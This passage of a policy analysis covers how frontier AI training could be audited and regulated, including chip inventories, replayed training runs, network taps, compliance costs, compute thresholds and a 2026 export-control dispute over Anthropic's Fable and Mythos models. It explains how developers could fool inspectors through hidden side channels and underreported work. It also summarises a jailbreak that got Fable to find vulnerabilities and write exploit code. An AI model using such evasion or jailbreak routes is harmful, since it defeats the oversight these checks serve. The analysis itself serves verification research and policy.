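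Inspectors can also use the inventory to calculate the most work the site could have done, and compare that with the jobs the owner declares. Suppose a site has the 290,000 H100s from the example, and its owner can account for 95 percent of their work over 100 days. The other 5 percent is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, about twelve times the training compute of DeepSeek-R1. Inspectors therefore need extremely accurate accounts of a very large data center's work to rule out a smaller forbidden run.

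Chips could record some of this information themselves. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would start only with approved software and log traces of what they run. Some of the security features this requires are already common because they also protect customers from hackers. But an inspector would have to trust a chip that another country may have designed or supplied, and owners might have to replace chips whose security is too weak. Baker and colleagues also say that checking whether a finished chip matches its published design is still an unsolved problem.

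Inspectors could also repeat parts of a declared training run. Developers regularly save the model's weights during training. An inspector would pick one of these saved versions at random, load it on a separate computer that both sides trust, and run the developer's code on the data that the developer says came next, until the following save. If the resulting weights match the developer's, that stretch of training probably happened as declared. Repeating one-thousandth of a 10^27 FLOP run would take 10^24 FLOP, or 100 days on 290 H100s.

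Researchers are still working on this method. The same calculation on many chips can come out slightly differently each time, because the chips round numbers in a different order, so inspectors have to allow some mismatch without allowing enough to hide cheating. A developer might also disguise data that teaches the model a forbidden skill. The repeated run would still match, since it would use the same data. Baker and colleagues call for tests that would detect code and data built to fool the check. Even a perfect match would show only that the declared run took place, so inspectors would still need to know what else the chips did.

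Power meters could help inspectors check whether a developer has declared all its jobs. Busy chips draw more electricity than idle ones, so a meter gives an estimate of the total work, which the declared jobs should add up to. But power is an imprecise guide to useful work. A developer whose run reached 40 percent of full speed could report 30 percent and use the missing quarter of the work for something else, and the chips would look busy throughout. To catch this, inspectors would have to know how fast the declared job could have run on that hardware and how much power it should have drawn. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, along with designing suitable sensors and tamper-proof server cases.

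Network taps would give more detail. Baker and colleagues consider taps on the connections between chips, which could reveal whether a cluster ran only the declared job. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes tapping the lines between the data center and the outside world. A device would compute hashes of all the traffic and send only those to the inspector. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The owner would keep the data itself. Later, the inspector would choose some of the hashes, and the owner would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to the inspector.

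Random checks of this kind can catch quite rare cheating. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k checks find at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one, however much data there is.

Much of the design guards against hidden messages. A dishonest owner could smuggle out information in the timing of data packets or in parts of the packet headers that normally don't matter, so the device would reset both. The owner also worries that the inspector's line might carry away trade secrets, so a simple optical splitter would give the owner a copy of everything the inspector receives.

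The device would make it hard to get the results of a secret computation out of the building, but only if someone also made sure that every line out passed through it and that nobody left with a disk. It would not stop the computation itself. Cankaya and colleagues have published only a design, and they estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

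Resident inspectors could watch for extra cables and missing disks, and they could start without any new technology. They would be poor at judging the computations, because servers look the same from the aisle whatever they are running. At eight chips per server, the example's 290,000 H100s would fill more than 36,000 servers. Interviews and protected whistleblower channels are also available now, but Baker and colleagues point out that their success depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are.

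Koopmanschap and Barten expect a combination of inspectors, cameras, sensors and repeated runs to be enough at monitored sites. They are confident partly because inspectors who can't settle a doubt can, as a last resort, cut the power to the whole building. This would prevent violations, but owners and governments would be unlikely to accept it as a routine answer to ambiguous readings. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about letting the chips keep running. They expect that cheats could get around the chip-based and sensor-based checks until researchers make substantial progress.

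### Does AI have a physical signature?

Steven Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, thinks the comparison with nuclear inspection fails. Bomb programs need enrichment plants or reactors, which satellites can see, and materials that inspectors can weigh. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) argues that internationally, AI development offers "no physical signature to detect, no material to interdict, no facility to inspect." A data center that trains language models differs only in degree from one used for advertising or weather forecasts. The chips are sold commercially, researchers publish the methods, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds.

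Most of Koonin's argument is wrong for frontier training. A rule about the size of a training run only requires that frontier training differ in degree from other computing, and no weather service operates 290,000 AI chips. The chips are a material that governments can interdict, as they already try to do with export controls, and fewer companies make them than make most industrial goods. Koonin also describes frontier development as the work of dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions, which is hard to reconcile with five companies holding 71 percent of the compute.

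Koonin's advertising example identifies a real weakness. Google and Meta run very large AI systems to choose advertisements and other content, so inspectors would need records and measurements from inside an enormous data center to learn whether it was training a frontier model. Koonin also doubts that authoritarian states would ever comply in a way others could check. That is a reason to expect them to refuse inspectors entry, but they would still have data centers to inspect.

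Koonin's argument is stronger for smaller models. He says that nobody could distinguish training a model with 70 billion weights on a rented cluster from forecasting the weather. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each word or word fragment in the training data. With 15 trillion fragments, such a model would take 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. About 1,800 H100s could do this in 100 days on 2 to 3 megawatts, and a facility that size would hardly stand out from the street.

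The cloud company would still know who rented 1,800 chips for three months and what they paid. It might not know what the customer ran on them, but an authority could require the company to report rentals of that size, and could then question the customer. A developer who owned the chips would leave fewer records.

Koonin is right about copied weights. At two bytes per weight, the same model is a 140-gigabyte file, small enough for a portable drive. A tap like the one Cankaya and colleagues propose would record the file being sent over a monitored line, but it would not help auditors find the copy afterwards.

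Koonin wants American developers to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to let a government body inspect those records in confidence. But he disputes that such domestic oversight can restrain development in the rest of the world.

### When fewer chips are enough

Auditing by counting chips depends on dangerous capabilities continuing to need many chips. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect that any threshold would have to fall over time to keep covering the same danger. If, for illustration, the compute needed fell to a third of its previous level each year, a capability that takes 290,000 chips today would take about 3,600 after four years. Faster chips would reduce that number further, and developers are learning to train over slow connections, which would let them spread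 a training run over many small sites or even consumer hardware.

Capability can also grow after training, when a model uses more computation on each answer. A developer might stay under a training limit and then let the model work on a problem for hours, or have it make a thousand attempts and keep the best. The training records would not show this. If auditors tested the model with a few minutes of computation per task, their results might not hold for a user who gave it a thousand times as much.

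A count of chips still sets some limit on heavy use of AI models, because that needs hardware too. The checks that Baker and colleagues describe apply to any work that occupies thousands of chips for months, including running a finished model for the public. But the usual units understate how fast this capacity is growing. H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic speed, while running a model also depends on memory and on communication between chips. When Epoch took these into account, it found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing power alone, so even an accurate chip count would have missed much of that growth.

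## What auditing and restriction cost

Even effective audits and restrictions have downsides, and different people bear them. Inspectors may learn secrets that belong to a developer, its customers or a government. Developers spend money to comply and may have to wait for a decision. A rule that prevents a lawful use of AI hurts the people who would have benefited, such as patients whose treatment arrives later. A country or company that obeys a rule may fall behind a rival that doesn't.

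Different rules impose different combinations of these burdens. A duty to publish a safety plan mostly takes up staff time. Inspections expose secrets, and a cap on training also means losing whatever benefits the larger models would have brought.

### What an inspector would learn

Suppose one data center runs a chatbot for paying customers, trains a company's next research model, and analyzes intelligence for the military. Inspectors want to confirm that nobody there has trained a model above an agreed size. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes much of what the inspectors might ask for and what else they could learn from it.

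| What inspectors ask for | Why they need it | What else they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | To calculate the largest possible run | How much computing power the state could mobilize in a crisis |
| How the chips connect | To see whether they could all work on one model | Bottlenecks that an attacker could target |
| How busy the chips are, hour by hour | To check that the declared jobs account for all the work | The pace of the company's experiments, outages, surges in military work |
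| Network traffic | To look for undeclared jobs | Which parts of the site serve the military |
| Training code and data | To confirm that a run matches its description | The company's most valuable methods |

A long series of measurements reveals more than a single one. Even inspectors who received only monthly totals could combine them with satellite images, hiring data and published papers to estimate when the next model was due. The owner also has to consider what future software might extract from the stored data.

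Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a set size in advance and let monitors check it. Under it, Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security could get worse over time. A state that fears espionage limits what inspectors may see. This makes the inspectors less sure that the state is complying, and opponents of the agreement in the other country use the doubt to demand more access. More access makes espionage easier, so the inspected state has more to fear. Better technology may not help, because software that can detect a forbidden run can also extract more secrets from the same data.

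Daley points to the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year, while the Soviet Union offered three. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept. Opponents of a ban could also argue that a country might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but how practical it was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. The treaty the two governments signed that year did not ban underground tests.

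Daley's proposed remedy is to make the evidence of compliance separable from everything else, which he calls filterability. Designers would specify what each monitoring device may reveal and test how much more an analyst could infer from repeated readings. They would also limit how long inspectors keep the data and let the inspected side check what left the building. The network device that Cankaya and colleagues designed has some of these features, since the inspector receives only hashes and the owner gets a copy.

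Researchers have measured and reduced this kind of leakage in six narrow verification tasks. Daley says it is still conjecture that anyone could do the same for a whole agreement against a hostile state, and no device can limit what spies and satellites learn separately. He also wants both sides to agree in advance on which ways of cheating the system must catch, and to have a panel they both trust test them. That would make it harder for opponents to raise a new hypothetical trick whenever a deal came close.

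Daley shows how this spiral could happen but doesn't show that it is inevitable. The INF Treaty's negotiators escaped it partly by using a sensor that revealed little beyond whether a missile was banned. Nobody has yet built an equivalent for a data center.

### The bioweapons protocol of 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but does not provide for inspectors. In 1994, its members set up talks on a protocol to add them. The protocol would have required countries to declare facilities capable of weapons work, accept routine visits, and allow short-notice investigations when another member suspected a violation, according to Tucker's *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol*. All 56 countries in the talks had to agree. The United States refused in July 2001, and the chairman saw no point in continuing without it.

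Ambassador Donald Mahley explained the refusal in *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001), a statement published by the State Department's International Information Programs. He said that a plant's capacity could reveal the size of its market, and its equipment layout could reveal why it was efficient. Visits might also expose the country's defenses against biological attack. The protocol let companies shield sensitive information, but Mahley feared that a company doing so would look as if it had something to hide. A competitor could then accuse it of making weapons, and it might have to reveal secrets to clear its name.

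Mahley also argued that the inspections would find nothing. The United States alone had thousands or even tens of thousands of relevant facilities, and the list kept changing. American officials had concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce reliable information. Tucker attributes part of the difficulty to modern equipment, which can grow a militarily significant quantity of a pathogen in days, and to automatic cleaning systems, which could remove every trace in hours.

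Mahley also doubted that the United States would ratify the text, and complained that some countries wanted to abolish export controls in return for accepting the protocol. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office disputed the second point. They found that the final draft required countries to have export controls on dual-use items, according to the Arms Control Association's *BWC Won't Harm Export Controls, GAO Says* (2003). Tucker reports that other governments in the talks thought the draft struck a reasonable balance despite its flaws.

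The failure therefore doesn't show that fear of exposure alone can defeat inspections. American officials expected to reveal secrets and learn almost nothing in return, and inspections of frontier AI would offer a better trade. Very large data centers are few, and nobody can remove the evidence of a training run that occupies one for months. For models small enough to train in an ordinary building, the trade would be much closer to the one Mahley rejected.

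Members of the Biological Weapons Convention still have no inspection system. In August 2026, they were negotiating a report, due in December, on how to strengthen the convention, according to CBW Events' *Picking up pace at the Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

### Paperwork, delay and the size of the firm

The AI laws now in force are much less intrusive, and complying with them mainly takes money and time. The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a loan. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) repeats an early official estimate that these duties would cost a company at most about €10,000 if it already followed standard business procedures. Some companies would pay another €3,000 to €7,500 to have their systems checked. The estimated total for the EU was €200 million to €600 million a year.

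*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites outside estimates of up to €400,000 for some systems, or 17 percent of development costs. The euro figure is forty times the Commission's basic estimate. Some of the difference may arise because firms that already test and document their products have less to add. All these numbers are forecasts, and the Commission conceded in November 2025 that there were no reliable calculations because most of the Act did not yet apply.

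The Commission surveyed companies that had promised to comply early and received 44 responses. More than half said that a duty to train their staff in AI had cost them extra because they weren't sure what it required. A sixth put this cost at €10,000 to €50,000 a year, at least as much as the Commission's early estimate for all the high-risk rules. Legislators added the duty during negotiations, after the Commission had made that estimate. The sample is small and overrepresents large companies, but the problem seems to have been the rule's vagueness more than its strictness.

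The Commission has since proposed to drop the training duty and to delay the high-risk rules until technical standards are ready, but no later than December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the changes could save up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of this would come from dropping the training duty.

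Fixed costs burden small firms most. A €10,000 bill is 1 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns €1 million, but negligible for a large company. After the Dodd-Frank Act tightened American financial rules in 2010, for example, 90 percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some kinds of mortgages and credit, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025).

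California avoided most of this problem by exempting small developers. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and puts its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. According to *SB 53 FAQs*, any training run large enough to fall under the law would cost tens of millions of dollars, more than a new start-up can afford.

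SB 53 is also cheap because legislators dropped the expensive parts of an earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required annual outside audits and safety measures before training began. It also allowed penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of computing for a first violation, while SB 53 caps them at $1 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a run that cost $80 million, the largest first penalty would fall from $8 million to $1 million. Because SB 53 leaves out the audit requirement, experience with it will provide little evidence of what a frontier audit costs.

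Official figures for the American laws are scarce. The California Legislature's analysis calls the cost of enforcing SB 53's whistleblower protections "unknown but potentially significant." New York's RAISE Act, which also took effect in 2026, also imposes safety and transparency duties on frontier developers, and a reliable figure for its cost is just as hard to find. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable." Its writer instead asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours.

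Delays could cost a frontier developer far more than paperwork. The 290,000 H100s for a run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about $9 billion at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, about $31,000 each. If the chips stay useful for four years, each idle day wastes about $6 million, so if an inspector stopped the run for a week to investigate a strange reading, the owner would lose more than $40 million. A delay between training and release would cost less because the company could use the chips for something else, though it would lose sales.

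The length of a delay depends partly on the regulator. China's mandatory security assessment delayed the release of Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, by about six months. Abiri reports that most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, once the authorities had standardized the documents.

### Nuclear inspection as a yardstick

The International Atomic Energy Agency carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, estimates how much production the world loses to such inspections. Nuclear energy sales make up about 0.4 percent of world output. If inspections stop the average plant for two days a year, the loss is 0.4 percent × 2/365, or about 0.002 percent of world output.

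Baker then makes a similar estimate for AI chips. Suppose a serious violation takes 10,000 chips for a year, and inspectors examine chips at random for signs of tampering or diversion. To have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the 10,000, they must examine about 2.3/10,000 of all chips, or 0.023 percent. With 20 million chips in the world, that means about 4,600 examinations. If each one puts 100 chips out of use for a day, the loss is

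0.023 percent × 100/365 ≈ 0.006 percent of what all AI chips produce.

Baker treats this as a share of world output by assuming that AI chips produce all of that output, a deliberately large overestimate. If they produced 2 percent of it, the loss would be about 0.0001 percent of world output, a twentieth of the nuclear figure.

Auditing becomes more burdensome as the forbidden project gets smaller. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs only 290 H100s for 100 days. Inspectors would have to examine 34 times as many chips to have the same chance of finding such a run, and about 0.2 percent of what AI chips produce would be lost. Each examination would also give inspectors another opportunity to see something secret.

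Baker presents these calculations as rough. They depend on inspectors being able to check a chip without learning what it has been computing, which will take further research, and they exclude the cost of that research and of replacing chips that lack the necessary security features. Baker also expects states to tolerate less expense for AI than for nuclear weapons, as long as they consider AI less dangerous.

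### The uses a restriction would prevent

A restriction that works perfectly still does harm if it prevents good uses along with bad ones. Koonin argues that this makes lasting restraint politically impossible. The main use of nuclear weapons is mass destruction, so most countries gave up little when they renounced them. Giving up more capable AI would mean giving up better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development, higher crop yields and more accurate weather forecasts. Koonin expects doctors, farmers, programmers and teachers to resist, and thinks no government could hold out against them indefinitely.

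Koonin lists these benefits without measuring them or estimating how many depend on models larger than today's. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let a hospital keep the AI it already uses, so patients would lose only later improvements. The people who would miss those improvements are also unlikely to fight for them. Koonin argues that climate agreements fail because their costs fall on identifiable groups right away, while their benefits are distant and widely shared. The same is true of the benefits of a model that nobody has trained yet. A farmer is unlikely to campaign for a weather forecast that doesn't exist, though the company that wants to build it probably will.

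Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues that clear rules can speed up AI development because companies and investors know what to expect. Abiri calls the opposing belief, that a country must abandon safety rules to win the AI race, "Regulation Sacrifice."

Much of the evidence comes from other industries. Britain's financial regulator lets firms test new products under supervision, which cut the average time to authorization by 40 percent. Firms that took part also raised 15 percent more money. The median time for American drug reviews fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress introduced fees and other reforms. These are substantial improvements over slower regulation, but even a well-run review delays a drug by about ten months compared with no review.

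Abiri also cites an analysis of 58 studies in which environmental rules encouraged innovation, and credits California's requirement for zero-emission cars with helping to create Tesla. A limit on training compute might also encourage innovation, but of a kind that undermines the limit, because developers would have more reason to find algorithms that do the same work with fewer chips. Abiri argues that American export controls had this effect, pushing Chinese developers toward more efficient methods.

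The evidence from AI itself is thin. IBM reports that data standards cut the time needed to clear outside data by 58 percent, but the standards were part of the company's own data management, not a response to a safety law. Abiri also presents a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main driver of growth, but the survey covered digital assets, including cryptocurrencies. Niestadt cites some scholars who fear that the AI Act's transparency duties will hinder innovation and others who expect greater public trust to help it.

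Abiri's argument is persuasive for rules that require reporting or testing, and Europe's experience with the vague training duty supports it. But it doesn't apply to a ban on large training runs. In nearly all of Abiri's examples, companies could still sell the product once they met the conditions, whereas a ban would stop companies from building larger models however clearly legislators wrote it.

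### Rivals who do not comply

Koonin doubts that anyone could verify an authoritarian state's compliance with an international agreement, and expects such an agreement to hold back only its honest members. Koonin points out that states have violated the bans on chemical and biological weapons after signing them, and have evaded export controls by buying through other countries. These cases show that states cheat, but not how much advantage they gained by it.

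The loss also depends on how long a technological lead would have lasted. In January 2024, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 percent in a popular ranking of chatbots by user preference. By February 2025 the lead was 1.7 percent, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power. Abiri concludes that a country that gives up safety rules gains only a few months' advantage.

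Someone who favors racing could draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures, since a country whose rivals are only months behind can lose its lead in a short pause. The two sides disagree about how much a few months matter. Daley points out that a leading country that expects its short lead to become permanent has little reason to join even a monitoring agreement, because the agreement would warn its rivals in time to respond. Countries that are behind might welcome that warning.

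An American testing requirement would not necessarily put American companies at a disadvantage, because their rivals may face rules too. China has required security assessments for public chatbots since 2023.

### How much harm a rule would have to prevent

A rule is worth having if the harm it prevents is at least as great as its cost. For one kind of disaster, the calculation is

required cut in yearly probability = yearly cost ÷ damage.

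SB 53 offers a starting point for estimating the damage. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The table excludes deaths and assumes world output of $110 trillion a year. Only the costs in its second and third rows come from published estimates.

| Yearly cost of the rule | Damage of $1 billion | Damage of $100 billion | Damage of $10 trillion |
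|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million, for reports from a few large developers | 1 percentage point | 0.01 points | 0.0001 points |
| $700 million, roughly the EU's upper estimate for its high-risk rules | 70 points | 0.7 points | 0.007 points |
| $7 billion, Baker's deliberately high figure for chip inspections | Never worth it | 7 points | 0.07 points |
| $1.1 trillion, for a training cap that costs 1 percent of world output | Never worth it | Never worth it | 11 points |

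Reporting rules are worth their cost even if they prevent very little harm. Inspections are harder to judge because the figure in the table leaves out the value of exposed secrets, which nobody has estimated. The case for a training cap depends almost entirely on how bad the disaster could be. Someone who fears that uncontrolled AI could kill most of humanity would put the damage far above $10 trillion and accept the cap for a small reduction in risk. If the worst they expected was a $100 billion cyberattack, they would reject the cap even if it were certain to work.

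## Choosing what to control: training, release or use

A rule can apply when a developer trains a model, when the developer releases it, or when somebody uses it. Regulators who wait know more, because they can test the finished model and watch what people do with it. But they also have less power over it, because by then the developer may have opened it to millions of customers and someone may have copied the weights.

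| Point of control | What it catches | Lawful activity it burdens | What it leaves unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Large runs, including those for models the developer never sells | Large commercial and scientific runs, dangerous or not | Small runs; copies of finished models |
| Release | Dangerous abilities that testers find in time | Customers who wait for a model or lose it | Models that stay inside the company |
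| Use | Harmful requests and suspicious customers | People who can't prove who they are; everyone's privacy | Anyone running the weights on their own machines |

### Thresholds in law

Nobody can test a model before it is trained, so rules on training use compute as a rough proxy for danger. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 considered both compute and dangerous abilities. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of weights and a wide range of uses. The model also had to be good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it was. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer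 had added safeguards to stop users from accessing the dangerous abilities.

A company could hardly apply this definition to a model it was still planning. So until the Commerce Department worked out better criteria, the order based the reporting duty on size. Companies had to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 if the data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. They had to describe the training, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, about 100,000 H100s, had to report its location and computing power. The duty didn't stop or delay any training run. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

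The European Union, California and New York have set their own thresholds for training compute. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can add models below the threshold that it considers risky. California's SB 53 starts at 10^26 FLOP and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original run. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. None of these laws bans a training run because of its size.

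DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would fall below all three thresholds, although it was close to the best models in the world when it came out in January 2025. Developers can also make a capable model cheaply by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a stronger one's answers to a huge number of questions. The smaller model's training run may be modest even if the stronger one's was enormous. Compute is therefore a reasonable way for authorities to decide which developers to question first, but a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

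### Limits in four proposals

Some proposed international agreements would go further and prohibit training above a set size. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in four of them: the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

| Proposal | Prohibits training above | Requires a license or monitoring above | Prohibits processing speeds above |
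|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring) | No limit given |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No lower tier given | No limit given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (license) | 10^19 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (license) | 10^20 FLOP per second |

The strictest limit would have prohibited DeepSeek-R1, while the loosest would allow a run 250 times as large. But the two proposals that share the loosest limit are less alike than they look. A speed of 10^19 FLOP per second is what 10,000 H100s can do at most. If a developer trained on that hardware at 40 percent of full speed, reaching 10^27 FLOP would take

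10^27 ÷ (0.4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^8 seconds, or nearly eight years.

At Aguirre's speed limit, the same run would take about 290 days. For a developer in a hurry, the speed limit in *A Narrow Path* is therefore much stricter than its limit on total compute.

### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP of training today. As in the earlier example, assume that the compute it needs falls by two-thirds each year and the price of compute halves every two years. If an H100 costs $31,000 and lasts four years, the roughly 8,000 chip-years for the first run cost about $61 million. The table leaves out electricity, buildings and staff.

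| Years from now | Compute the ability needs | Chip cost of the ability | Chip cost of any 10^26 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | $61 million | $61 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $3.4 million | $31 million |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | $190,000 | $15 million |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^23 | $11,000 | $8 million |

If legislators leave the threshold at 10^26, after four years a developer can produce the dangerous ability with a run 81 times smaller than the threshold, which doesn't have to be reported. A reportable run also costs a quarter of what it did, so more ordinary companies have to file reports. If legislators instead lower the threshold to keep covering the ability, after four years they are regulating university departments and small firms with $190,000 to spend, and after six years they are regulating hobbyists.

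California's revenue exemption protects small firms from this, but it would also spare a rich laboratory that sells nothing.

A fixed threshold is still useful for the first few years. New abilities usually appear first in the largest models, so a government can use a reporting rule to learn about an ability while only a handful of companies can produce it. The government then has a few years to fix vulnerable software or tighten DNA order screening before many more developers can produce the ability.

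### Testing before release

A rule on release can cover models based on their test results instead of compute. President Trump's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does this for cyberattacks. Under the order, officials develop classified tests of AI models' cyberattack capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models."

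A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and the two may choose those partners together. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. An earlier draft, which Trump declined to sign in May, set this period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

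Tests of ability avoid the efficiency problem, because a small model that breaks into computers as well as a large one gets the same score. But these tests cover only cyber abilities, so being able to help someone design a biological virus wouldn't make a model qualify. The secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether officials have chosen a sensible threshold or treat companies equally. The government finished the framework by its August 1 deadline without disclosing the contents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. It had still not published them on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

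Koonin doubts that formal safety tests would work even as a condition of release, because the risks are so broad, the uses so varied, and the technology so quick to change. This is a good objection to treating a passed test as proof of safety, but a weaker one to using tests to find particular dangers, since if a model writes working exploits in a test, the test shows that it can.

Three proposals in Congress would give the government compulsory powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by December 4, 2026.

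The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, only seven weeks after publishing a draft, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The July version would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. One supporter, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that competing private verifiers could keep up with the technology better than fixed rules. But verifiers might also compete to be lenient if developers can choose their own auditor. Trahan's December revision sets no binding federal safety standards.

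Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, depends less on release. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

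### The dispute over Fable

The United States had already blocked a release in June 2026, without any of these bills. Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it for defensive work.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter under the export-control laws, requiring it to get a license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off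 both models for every customer.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed the government had learned of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

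Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had used the jailbreak to make Fable identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the claim is specific enough for others to check, and the Commerce Department's letter contained no evidence against it.

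On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, asked the department whether other models had the same ability, including open-weight ones that remained in public use, and whether officials had tested them all against the same standard. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, they also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

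On June 26, the department let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 without a license. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter as saying that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress." The department dropped the license requirement for both models on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the jailbreak more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The decision doesn't show who was right, since officials might have lifted the restriction because the fix worked or because the danger had been small all along.

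The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable sends a question and gets an answer without receiving the weights or the code, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that a foreign company might copy the model's abilities through distillation. However, the essay notes that showing a foreigner a program in machine-readable form isn't treated as this kind of export, even though an expert can reconstruct the source code with a lot of work. If that reasoning is right, export law can restrict the transfer of weights, but a general rule on access would need a new law.

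The department often sends private letters that require licenses to export chip technology to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

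A government can act quickly while a company still holds the weights. In this dispute, the models were withdrawn worldwide within hours. But a poorly targeted order can also stop a lot of lawful use. This one was about foreigners, yet it also cut off Americans, including defenders who were using Mythos to secure software. A published standard and a way to check customers would have prevented much of this damage.

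### Models that nobody releases

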